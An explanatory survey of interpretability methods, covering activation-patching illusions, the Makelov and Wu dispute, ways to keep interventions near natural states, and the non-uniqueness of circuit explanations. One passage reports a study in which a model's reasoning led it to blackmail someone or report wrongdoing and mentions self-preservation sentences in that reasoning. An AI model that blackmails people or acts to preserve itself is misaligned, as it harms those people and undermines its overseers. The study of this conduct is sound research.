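Their main check splits a direction into a null-space part, which has no effect on the perceptron's output, and a perpendicular row-space part. The layer has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so the null space makes up at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions. If patching the row-space part alone works about as well as patching the full direction, this is evidence against the illusion.

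| Patched | Fall in logit difference | Model switches to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole perceptron | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

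A 100% fall in the logit difference would make the two names equally likely. Patching the whole perceptron made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part.

The residual stream direction kept most of its effect. Later components together read every direction in the residual stream, so Makelov and colleagues defined the null-space as the directions that the three main copying heads do not read. They also found that the residual stream direction was close to the one that most affects those heads' attention (cosine similarity 0.78). Only the heads known to send the signal wrote different values to the residual stream direction for the two name orders.

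In the perceptron, the null-space part distinguished the two name orders much more clearly than the row-space part, as the three-number example suggests. The illusion also occurred with 100-dimensional subspaces. Patching one such subspace lowered the logit difference by 62%, but by only 17% once the null-space and row-space parts could no longer act through each other.

In one check, Makelov and colleagues gave a copy of the perceptron random weights, trained a direction on its activations, and added the resulting change in the copy's output to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference more than patching the direction in the real perceptron had.

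### Changing a fact

Makelov and colleagues repeated the experiment on 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, training a separate direction for each pair. A successful patch might make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The patches often succeeded, but not when they patched only the direction's row-space part or replaced the perceptron's whole activation. The difference between the two subjects' activations aligned more closely with the null-space part (a cosine similarity of about 0.9) than with the row-space part (about 0.4).

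Makelov and colleagues connect this illusion to an older puzzle about editing facts. Meng and colleagues edit a fact by changing a perceptron's output weights so that its output shifts along a single direction, and such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues found interventions on single directions that closely matched these edits in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the null-space part, the interventions achieved less than 0.1% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit may therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

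They recommend patching directions at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, which every update at a token position passes through. They also recommend checking which components write to a direction and which read from it, as well as whether the final answer changes.

### Why Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion"

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* is by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop alignment search. They accept that the patches work as described, but regard them as "simply discoveries about distributed representations".

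They first apply the row-space check to h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Its null-space part is (0, −0.4, 0.8) and its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching h₃ from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching just the row-space part changes it only to 1.8. The check therefore removes 80% of the effect of a direction that copies the input.

This figure depends on leaving the row-space part at its original length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and write that this would make the loss even larger. With the weights given, however, rescaling removes the loss entirely:

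| Direction | Full effect | Row-space part as it is | Row-space part rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Sum of h₁ and h₂ | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Natural variation, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Wu and colleagues' conclusion about the toy network still holds after this correction, because the check fails to separate good directions from bad ones with or without rescaling. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction does better than the other two. With rescaling, all three pass, because the toy network has one output and therefore only one row-space direction, (0, 2, 1). The check can be more informative in GPT-2's perceptron, whose 768 outputs allow many row-space directions.

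Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that follows the natural variation of a network's activations will usually have a null-space part, because activations can vary in ways that don't affect later layers. For example, natural inputs move the three-number state along (1, 0, 1), which lies partly in the null-space. Ordinary patches of whole neurons have a null-space part too. If having one made a result illusory, many good explanations would be illusions.

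They defend the disputed direction itself by describing the network with different axes:

k₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

k₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

output = √2 k₁ + √2 k₂ + h₃ = x − x + x.

In this description, k₁ carries one copy of x to the output, k₂ cancels it, and h₃ carries another copy. Patching k₁ replaces the first copy, so the output becomes the donor's value. Changing the axes leaves the network's states and outputs the same, and linear algebra gives no reason to prefer the old ones. Wu and colleagues developed alignment search because networks often spread information over combinations of neurons, so they see no reason to treat h₁ and h₂ as the true units.

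Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network. In an appendix, they rotate its axes so that the illusory direction takes the role of h₃, one of the other two axes becomes a disconnected direction, and the other becomes a dormant one. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the perceptron's activations with the residual stream. They expect this to give a less natural explanation, since perceptrons and attention heads seem to do different kinds of work.

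### Objections to the experiments

Wu and colleagues interpret an accuracy of 4.2% as a failed search, because GPT-2 gets about 92% of the prompts right. They also object to measuring success by the fall in logit difference. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half but the answer stays the same.

That example starts from nearly even odds, though, and GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.3. A 46.7% fall in that difference would cut the odds in favour of the correct name from about 27:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since several usually carry a signal together.

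The objection to the factual recall experiment is harder to answer. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to satisfy the hypothesis "give the donor's answer". Wu and colleagues consider this hypothesis uninteresting and would train on many facts and test on others. In the published version of the illusion paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) write that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Geiger, who had co-written the reply, is also an author of this version, which still uses the word "illusion". Overfitting explains the name-order result less well, because that direction worked on new names and a new template.

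Wu and colleagues also discount the evidence that the null-space part separates the two name orders more clearly, because such a correlation does not show that this part affects the answer.

### Where the disagreement lies

Wu and colleagues repeated the search and obtained nearly the same accuracies, 4% in the perceptron and 70% in the residual stream. At the attention output of layer 8, a learned direction reached about 48%, while directions in single heads reached 0%. They infer that the heads encode the name order jointly, which patching one head at a time would miss.

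Both sides therefore accept that a direction inside the perceptron can lower the logit difference and that a direction in the residual stream works much better. They also agree that directions like the disputed one will be common. They disagree about what an explanation has to do. Wu and colleagues consider a simplified description faithful if it predicts the results of a stated set of interventions, and several descriptions can meet that standard. Makelov and colleagues want an explanation to identify the pathways the model uses on normal inputs.

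Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that the perceptron could contain two subspaces whose effects cancel, like k₁ and k₂. They consider this unlikely. Their argument implies that almost any perceptron between two components that communicate through the residual stream has a similar direction, and it would be surprising if all of those perceptrons contributed to the task.

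The result with random weights is good evidence that training did not put a name-order mechanism in this perceptron. It does not refute Wu and colleagues' description, because a random layer also transforms information about its input, and patching can make use of this. But the description does not support the stronger claim that GPT-2 relies on the perceptron to work out which name to give, which is usually what researchers want to know when they search for a direction.

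### Is the learned effect larger than the whole?

One way to reduce the risk is to stop selecting directions by their effect on the answer. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead divides the activation space into subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible. In the three-number network, this would keep h₁ and h₃ together, because each determines the other, and would not select the sum of h₁ and h₂. The paper uses this argument to defend its own patches in the residual stream, but the argument does not test whether illusions occur.

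Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare each learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. The whole-state patch involves no training and transfers everything that differs between the two runs there. Let Δ be that difference and w the sensitivity of the output to each activation. For small changes, and exactly in a linear network,

effect of patching v = (w · v)(v · Δ)

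effect of patching the whole state = w · Δ.

If an experimenter splits the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others opposes it.

In the three-number example, Δ is (2, 0, 2) and w is (0, 2, 1), so patching the whole state raises the output by 2. Patching only the illusory direction also raises it by 2. Patching only the strongest direction, halfway between w and Δ, raises it by 4.16, and patching the remaining directions would lower it by 2.16. A search that rewards larger effects will therefore select a direction with a larger effect than the whole-state patch.

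Tanyel and Ayvaz found this overshoot across fourteen language models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, patching the whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. Alignment search with its usual training objective exceeded this effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where any direction could exceed it. Its median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times that of replacing the prompt, depending on the model. When they instead trained the search to match the effect of replacing the prompt, the median difference was only 3.0%, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

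In six smaller models, patching a learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, patching the learned direction changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this the signature of the illusion. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt.

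A larger example comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, which was asked to judge a film from the sentence "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." At the word "cherished" in layer 10, patching the whole state had 9% of the effect of replacing the prompt, while patching only the learned direction had 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept all later attention patterns fixed, the effect of patching the direction fell to 9%, so the patch had worked mainly by making later tokens attend more to that word.

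Testing on new examples, as Wu and colleagues recommend, does not reliably expose the excess. On the Mary-and-John task with two names, the excess persisted on unseen templates in all 13 cases, but on other tasks it often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside every learned effect. If the whole state has no effect, they advise against treating the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that location. Two features that cancel each other would not change this advice, because only their net effect reaches the output. But the comparison cannot rule out a description like x − x + x, in which the net effect of k₁ and k₂ is also zero.

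The comparison with patching the whole state also measures only the size of an effect, so it doesn't show whether a direction represents the intended variable. In GPT-2, it flags the perceptron direction (46.7% against −8%), but also the residual stream direction that passed Makelov and colleagues' checks (140.7% against 123.6%). It does not flag the illusory direction in the three-number network, because that direction's effect equals that of the whole state.

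## Keeping interventions close to the model's normal states

To keep an intervention realistic, researchers can choose the donor prompt carefully, correct a state after editing it, train a patch to resemble natural activations, or flag results from unusual states. Each method can reduce the risk that later layers respond to an artificial state in a way they never would in normal use. But the parts of a natural state are correlated, so an edit that stays natural usually changes several things at once. The experimenter then can't tell which change caused the effect, which is the problem free interventions were supposed to remove.

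### Matched donor prompts

The simplest precaution is to take the donor activation from a prompt that differs from the current one in only one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Suppose an experimenter copies some of the numbers in an activation from the donor and keeps the rest. The patched state differs from the current state only in the copied numbers, and from the donor state only in the others. By Pythagoras,

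(distance to current state)² + (distance to donor state)² = (distance between the two states)².

The distance from the patched state to the nearer of the two natural states is therefore at most about 71% of the distance between them. In the disc example, the two natural points on the edge are 1.41r apart, and the patched point is r from each. If the donor were a tenth as far away, the patched point would be at most 0.1r from a natural one. The same limit applies to patches along a direction.

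Keeping the shift small does not guarantee a reliable result, since Liu and Chen's planted pathways responded to small shifts too. Using a matched donor prompt also leaves untested anything the two prompts have in common.

### Moving along a curve

Steering needs a different approach because the experimenter often wants states between two natural ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven days of the week lie roughly on a circle. If the days were equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the centre, where there are no days. A path along the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

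*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compares the two routes:

1. Run questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and average the layer 28 activations for each answer, after compressing them to 64 dimensions.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the averages.
3. Replace the activation with 50 points in turn along the curve between two days, then with 50 points along the straight line.
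4. Measure how far the resulting probabilities are from a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs.

| Task | Distance from normal outputs, curve | Distance, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The probability moved steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the line, the model sometimes gave unrelated words more probability than any single answer.

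In the reverse experiment, an optimiser searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, without being told to follow the activation curve. Its solutions for the days of the week matched the curve better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42). *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise reports that steering in a straight line took a model's predictions much further from the intended distribution than steering along a fitted curve did.

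This requires a concept whose values are known and can be ordered. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) proposes learning the surface with an autoencoder instead, so the activations don't need labels. The measurements above also cover only the outputs, not the pathways that produced them.

### A generative model of activations

A more general approach is to learn what natural activations look like and use that knowledge to correct edited ones. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, on a billion residual stream activations from ordinary web text. To correct a steered activation, they first rescale it and mix it with random noise:

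noisy activation = 0.5 × steered activation + 0.5 × noise.

The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 small steps. It was trained only on natural activations, so its output tends to resemble one. Adding more noise lets the diffusion model correct more of the activation, but also erases more of the intended edit.

Luo and colleagues tested this on 500 sparse autoencoder features in Llama 8B. At equal fluency, the corrected activations produced text that another language model scored as a better match for the intended concept. They found similar gains when steering a chat model towards three personality traits. In a smaller model, the correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation.

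Applying the correction to unedited activations raised Llama 8B's prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. Because the correction itself raises the loss, an experimenter who wants to measure a small effect should compare the corrected edit with an unedited activation that has gone through the same correction.

Luo and colleagues describe activations generated from pure noise as nearly indistinguishable from real ones. By their own measure, the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets, this is more convincing for the smaller model:

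| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Best diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The sparse autoencoder had an easier task because it started from real activations. Larger diffusion models did better on Llama 1B, so more computing power would probably narrow the remaining gap.

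The diffusion model treats each token separately, so it can't detect an unnatural combination of activations at different positions. The steering tests show that corrected edits give better control over the text, but they don't test whether those edits work through the model's usual mechanism.

### Training a patch towards natural states

Grant and colleagues add a term, the counterfactual latent loss, to the usual objective of distributed alignment search. It penalizes patched activations that are far from natural ones, so the correction happens during the search for a patch rather than after it.

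Suppose a patch should produce a state in which one variable has the value u and another has the value w. The researcher collects activations from inputs that really have both values and averages them. With ĥ for the patched state and c for this average, the penalty is

L = ½ ‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c).

The penalty L is smallest when the patched state is close to the average and points in the same direction. The search minimises its usual loss plus εL, where ε sets the strength of the penalty.

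On a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. Few inputs in the existing dataset had exactly the right values, so Grant and colleagues had to generate a suitable input for every patch. If no input has both values, the method has nothing to average, so it depends on a form of positivity that an ordinary patch does not require.

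Grant and colleagues report more detailed results for an artificial task. Each activation had two meaningful features, one near −1 or 1 and the other near 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, plus 16 noise values. A small network learned to sort the ten combinations of features into classes. They applied the penalty only within the directions that the search had assigned to each variable, and used it in place of the usual loss.

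| Training objective | Earth mover's distance from natural states | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 | 99.9% |

They also trained on a closely spaced group of classes and tested on a widely spaced one, and vice versa. The new loss transferred better. Over 30 searches, the distance from natural states explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the other group. But the benefit was small, since on their fitted line, reducing that distance from 0.032 to 0.007 corresponds to an accuracy gain of about 0.9 percentage points.

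### Flagging unusual states

Another option is to leave the patch alone and report how unusual the resulting state was. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the models that score answers during language model training, includes a check of this kind. It estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of a component's normal activations, then computes the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation a:

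D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) ).

This distance accounts for correlations. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but D is 1.03 for the first and 4.47 for the second, because the neurons rarely have opposite signs. Checking each neuron's range separately would not distinguish the two states.

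The library flags a patch if D is above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference in score between the two answers, and pernicious otherwise. The reliability score is the share of components without a pernicious patch, and the library warns the user when this score falls below 0.7.

Nadaf reports no tests of these rules, and the threshold looks wrong for activations with many dimensions. If normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution with d dimensions, D² averages d. Activations in the paper's models have 4,096 dimensions, so D would be about 64 for an ordinary activation. Taken literally, a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every activation, and the reliability score would then only count how many components have small effects. A researcher could avoid this by setting the threshold from the distances of natural activations that were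 not used to estimate μ and Σ.

A better threshold would not help with curved distributions. The centre of the weekday circle is the mean of the seven days, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0 and it looks like the most normal state possible.

Grant and colleagues suggest a check that also uses the network's behaviour. The researcher fits a flat surface through the natural states closest to the patched one, then adds the patched state's offset from that surface to many other natural states. If the output hardly changes for any of them, the divergence counts as harmless. With a strict tolerance, this check would flag both patches on their four-number network, including the one that worked through a unit the network normally uses. A flag is therefore a reason to look at what the later layers did, but it doesn't settle whether the result is misleading.

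### Why natural edits bring confounding back

Projecting a state onto the nearest natural one can distort the intervention. In the disc example, the patch changed one coordinate to r and kept the other at r, but the nearest natural state has both coordinates at 0.71r. The projection therefore reduces the change the experimenter wanted and alters the coordinate that was supposed to stay fixed.

In the adding network, h₃ is unused but normally equals h₁ + h₂, the sum that the network outputs. On the prompt "1 2 3", raising h₃ from 6 to 9 leaves the output at 6 but creates a state that no prompt produces. To make the state natural, the experimenter must also raise h₁ and h₂ by a total of 3, which changes the output to 9. The unused h₃ then appears to control the output, as it did in purely observational data.

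*The Tangled Web They Weave* shows the same thing in small networks. Its method, coherent counterfactual ablation, lowers a neuron's activation by changing the network's input. It calculates how the neuron responds to the input, moves the input by the smallest step that lowers the activation, and repeats this until the activation is zero. The network computes everything else as usual. Every state along the way is one that some input produces, but the other neurons' activations can change too.

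One test network sorts points on a plane into four quadrants. Its first layer detects whether x and y are positive or negative, and its second layer has a neuron for each quadrant. The first links to appear ran in both directions. Ablating a first-layer neuron changed a quadrant neuron, as expected, but ablating the quadrant neuron also changed the first-layer neurons that feed it.

A later neuron cannot influence an earlier one in this network. To switch off the quadrant neuron naturally, the method has to move the point towards another quadrant, which also changes what the first layer detects. The input affects both activations, so it confounds the link between them. Only 40% of the links went from a neuron to one it feeds directly. The method is meant to find groups of neurons that help represent the same feature, and two-way links may be useful for that, but they don't show which neuron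 affects which.

Natural edits can isolate a variable if it varies independently of the others. In another experiment from *Manifold Steering*, a language model received a random walk over words arranged in a 5 × 5 grid and learned the layout from the text alone. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface moved the model's predictions up or down the grid while barely changing the column. This worked because every combination of row and column occurred, whereas h₃ never varies separately from h₁ + h₂.

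### An older version of the dispute

Researchers who used Shapley values to explain predictions argued about the same trade-off in 2020. Shapley values divide a prediction among its input features. The method reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the expected prediction, averaged over all possible orders. To compute an expected prediction, it must fill in the features it hasn't revealed yet.

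Suppose the program is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and we want to explain its prediction at (1, 1). In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and 0 and 1 are equally common. Independent sampling draws the missing feature's value without regard to the known feature, while conditional sampling draws it from cases where the known feature has the same value.

| Revealed | Expected prediction, independent | Expected prediction, conditional |
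|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features, the credit for x₂ is the average of its effect when revealed first and when revealed second. Under independent sampling, this is (0 + 0)/2 = 0, and x₁ gets the whole 0.5. Under conditional sampling, the credit for x₂ is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, and x₁ gets the same.

Dominik Janzing and colleagues defended independent sampling because explaining a program means finding out what happens when its inputs are set to certain values, which is a question about interventions. The program never reads x₂, so by their argument x₂ should get no credit. Christopher Frye and colleagues objected that independent sampling runs the program on impossible inputs, here (1, 0) and (0, 1), where its output may be meaningless.

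A small change to the program shows why this matters. Let

g = x₁ + 4x₁(1 − x₂).

g gives the same answers as f on the two cases that occur. But g(1, 0) is 5, so independent sampling now assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. These attributions for an ordinary prediction of 1 depend on an output that no user will ever see. Conditional sampling still assigns 0.25 to each feature.

Conditional sampling also gives each feature 0.25 for f = x₂, since that program agrees with the others on every real case. It therefore measures how informative a feature is about the prediction, but can't show which feature the program reads. For a claim about a network's mechanism, this is a more serious defect than an occasional strange input, because an experimenter can look for strange inputs and check their effects, but no amount of natural data would distinguish x₁ from x₂.

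Resampling one component without regard to the rest of the current state corresponds to independent sampling, while projection and generative correction are closer to conditional sampling.

### Resampling a step of reasoning

Sampling text avoids part of this trade-off. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the program samples each token from the model's probabilities. If a researcher stops the model before a particular sentence and lets it continue many times, it will write different sentences after exactly the same text. Only chance determines which sentence appears, so no common cause links it to what follows. The model could also have produced each continuation in normal use. Repeating the sampling in this way amounts to a randomised experiment, and positivity holds for any sentence the model sometimes writes at that point.

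In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar and colleagues compared this kind of replacement with less natural ones. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing, they replaced sentences in its reasoning and measured how often it still did so.

| Source of the replacement sentence | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|
| Written by hand | near zero |
| Another model | near zero |
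| The same model in another context | near zero |
| The same model, resampled at that point | much larger, up to a 100% reduction for some types of sentence |

The outside sentences often did not fit the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored them or quickly returned to its earlier plan. A researcher using only handwritten edits could have concluded that the reasoning had little influence on the decision. Unnatural activations can make a component look more important than it is, but here unnatural text had the opposite effect.

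Sentences about self-preservation had little effect with any of the methods, including resampling. This suggests that they did not drive the decision, even though they may look like an obvious motive. It also shows that resampling did not make every sentence look important.

The resampled sentence can still differ from the original in wording, tone and content at once. The experiment shows that replacing the sentence changed the decision, but researchers need further comparisons to find out which difference mattered. If the model almost never writes the sentence of interest, they would need a very large number of samples or would have to write it by hand.

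### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

Prompt edits avoid unnatural internal states in much the same way, as long as the new prompt is something a user might write. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used them to test explanations of behaviour in real conversations. Their system, CHIVE, runs in four steps:

1. Sample 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts.
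2. Have a language model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviours.
3. Have an AI agent run 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. Each experiment edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a separate model judge how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, leaving the arithmetic unchanged, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. These edits support the explanation that Gemma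 relied on the usual meanings of the names.

Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured results as ground truth, but not the written explanations, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. They count an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15. The gap between these thresholds is sensible because the samples are small. If the true rate is 50% both before and after an edit, the rates in two samples of 30 responses will typically differ by about 13 points by chance.

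Isolating a single cause is a problem here too. Some edits change several things at once, and some behaviours, such as whether a story's heroine is named Sarah or Anna, shift after any small rewording. Karvonen and colleagues used language models to filter out such cases, though their main conclusions were the same without the filters. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which ran CHIVE on a newer Qwen model, the model that described each edit received the original and edited conversations but not the edit's effect on the behaviour, so it could not tailor the description to the result.

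Karvonen and colleagues then used the experiments to test three tools that turn activations into readable descriptions. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. Agents with a tool did no better than agents with only the conversation. This was true for both target models in the main test and for agents from three companies.

The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool's output included an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. The agents could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out patching and steering because these would come close to running the experiment whose result the agents were supposed to predict.

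In a summary for Anthropic, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive evidence and checking them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. Prompt edits can't check every claim. A prompt edit can change every activation after it, so it doesn't show which component was responsible. It is also hard to write a prompt that removes only a model's unstated representation that it is being tested and leaves its other representations of the situation intact. In such cases an experimenter may have to intervene on the activations directly and accept putting the model in a less natural state.

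## What unlimited interventions leave undetermined

Researchers can measure the exact effect of a given change on a given input by rerunning the network, but they still have to decide which change to make and which explanation the effect supports. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the evidence and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. Free interventions identify many effects that an epidemiologist can only estimate, but they often leave more than one possible explanation of how a network works.

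### Choosing the variables

The network that checks whether two inputs are both 1 outputs "false" on (0, 1). Whether it would have output "true" if it had represented the first input as 1 depends on what counts as that representation. Patching h₁ from (1, 1) left the output at "false", while patching along a direction that combined h₁ and h₂ changed it to "true". Both results are exact, but they treat different things as the network's representation of the first input. The program contains h₁ and h₂ but has no variable labeled as that representation.

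A researcher studying a language model has to choose whether to describe it in terms of neurons, attention heads, directions or the features of a sparse autoencoder, and these descriptions need not agree. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one.

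Joshi and colleagues discuss a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts. If every pair that differs in sentiment also differs in topic, the method cannot separate the two. More data helps only if it includes pairs that differ in sentiment but not in topic. This resembles a failure of positivity, but for concepts instead of activations. The experimenter can set the activations to any value, but has no examples showing which values would change the sentiment and leave the topic alone.

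### Too many circuits to test

If the researcher settles on attention heads, a circuit is a subset of the heads, and n heads have 2ⁿ subsets because each head is either in or out. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2.2 × 10⁴³. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years. This count leaves out the multilayer perceptrons and the connections between heads, and allows only one replacement value.

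Researchers therefore search a tiny fraction of the possible circuits, and many others may pass the same tests as the one they find. They can count the others only in a network small enough to test exhaustively.

### Several explanations of one small network

The usual test case is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This network computes it, answering "true" when its output is above 0.5:

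u₁ = x₁ + x₂

u₂ = ReLU(3x₁ + 3x₂ − 2)

output = 2u₁ − u₂.

| Input | u₁ | u₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0 |

XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false. We can read u₁ as OR, counting the values 1 and 2 as "true", and u₂ as AND, counting only the value 4 as "true". We can also read u₁ as AND and u₂ as OR, and both readings fit all four inputs.

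We can test the two readings with a patch. Suppose we insert u₁ = 2 from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1), where u₂ is 1. The answer should stay "true" if u₁ stands for OR and become "false" if it stands for AND. The output is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, so the answer stays "true", which rules out the AND reading. The OR reading also predicts the answer for every other combination of u₁ and u₂ that a patch can create.

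Interventions don't always break such ties. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and looked for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first:** They tested every possible circuit by deleting all other neurons and connections. 85 circuits still gave the right answers. For each of these, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations.
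- **Algorithm first:** They took two ways to build XOR from simpler gates, and searched for groups of neurons where swapping activations between runs always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first approach, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, though the decline stopped at about four gates.

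These counts make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is. Two circuits count as separate explanations even if they differ in only one connection, and a network with redundant causes may contain two circuits that can each perform the task. The matches for two different algorithms are harder to explain away, because those algorithms posit different intermediate steps.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to large networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. But these layers had only three neurons each, because nobody can enumerate the circuits in a wide layer.

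A series of online posts examines whether stricter tests can single out one circuit in an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. One post, *How far can observation take us*, compares circuits by their outputs alone. Several circuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, and some of them had the same number of connections, so choosing the simplest did not leave a single circuit. Adding noise to the inputs or multiplying them by ten did not clearly separate the two best circuits either.

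A later post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats the circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its surroundings, then patches each in both directions.

| Test | Patch | A good circuit should |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean circuit into a corrupted run | restore the behaviour |
| Necessity | Corrupted circuit into a clean run | break the behaviour |
| Completeness | Clean surroundings into a corrupted run | leave the behaviour broken |
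| Independence | Corrupted surroundings into a clean run | leave the behaviour intact |

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, the two properties that researchers test most often. Only one set of neurons had the highest scores on the other two tests. But several circuits with these neurons and different connections had identical scores.

The tests for sufficiency and independence both combine a clean circuit with corrupted surroundings, but they can give different results because the patch fixes only the circuit or only the surroundings, and the unpatched part recomputes its later activations in response.

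Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that have different basic quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network could likewise use any explanation that works. But explanations that give the same results on every test so far may differ on the next one, as the two readings of u₁ and u₂ did once we tried a patch. Someone who relies on one therefore needs to know which intervention tests it has passed.

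### Maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for an algorithm's variables along rotated directions of the activation space, but the definition of a match allows any reversible map from activations to new coordinates, including a highly nonlinear one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few further assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it if the map is unrestricted.

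Two of the assumptions suggest why. One is that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer. A flexible enough map can therefore recover the input from an activation, and so the value that any variable in the algorithm should have. The other is that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that leads to it. After a swap, the map can therefore select an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map is then computing the algorithm itself, so the match is not evidence of how the network computes its answers.

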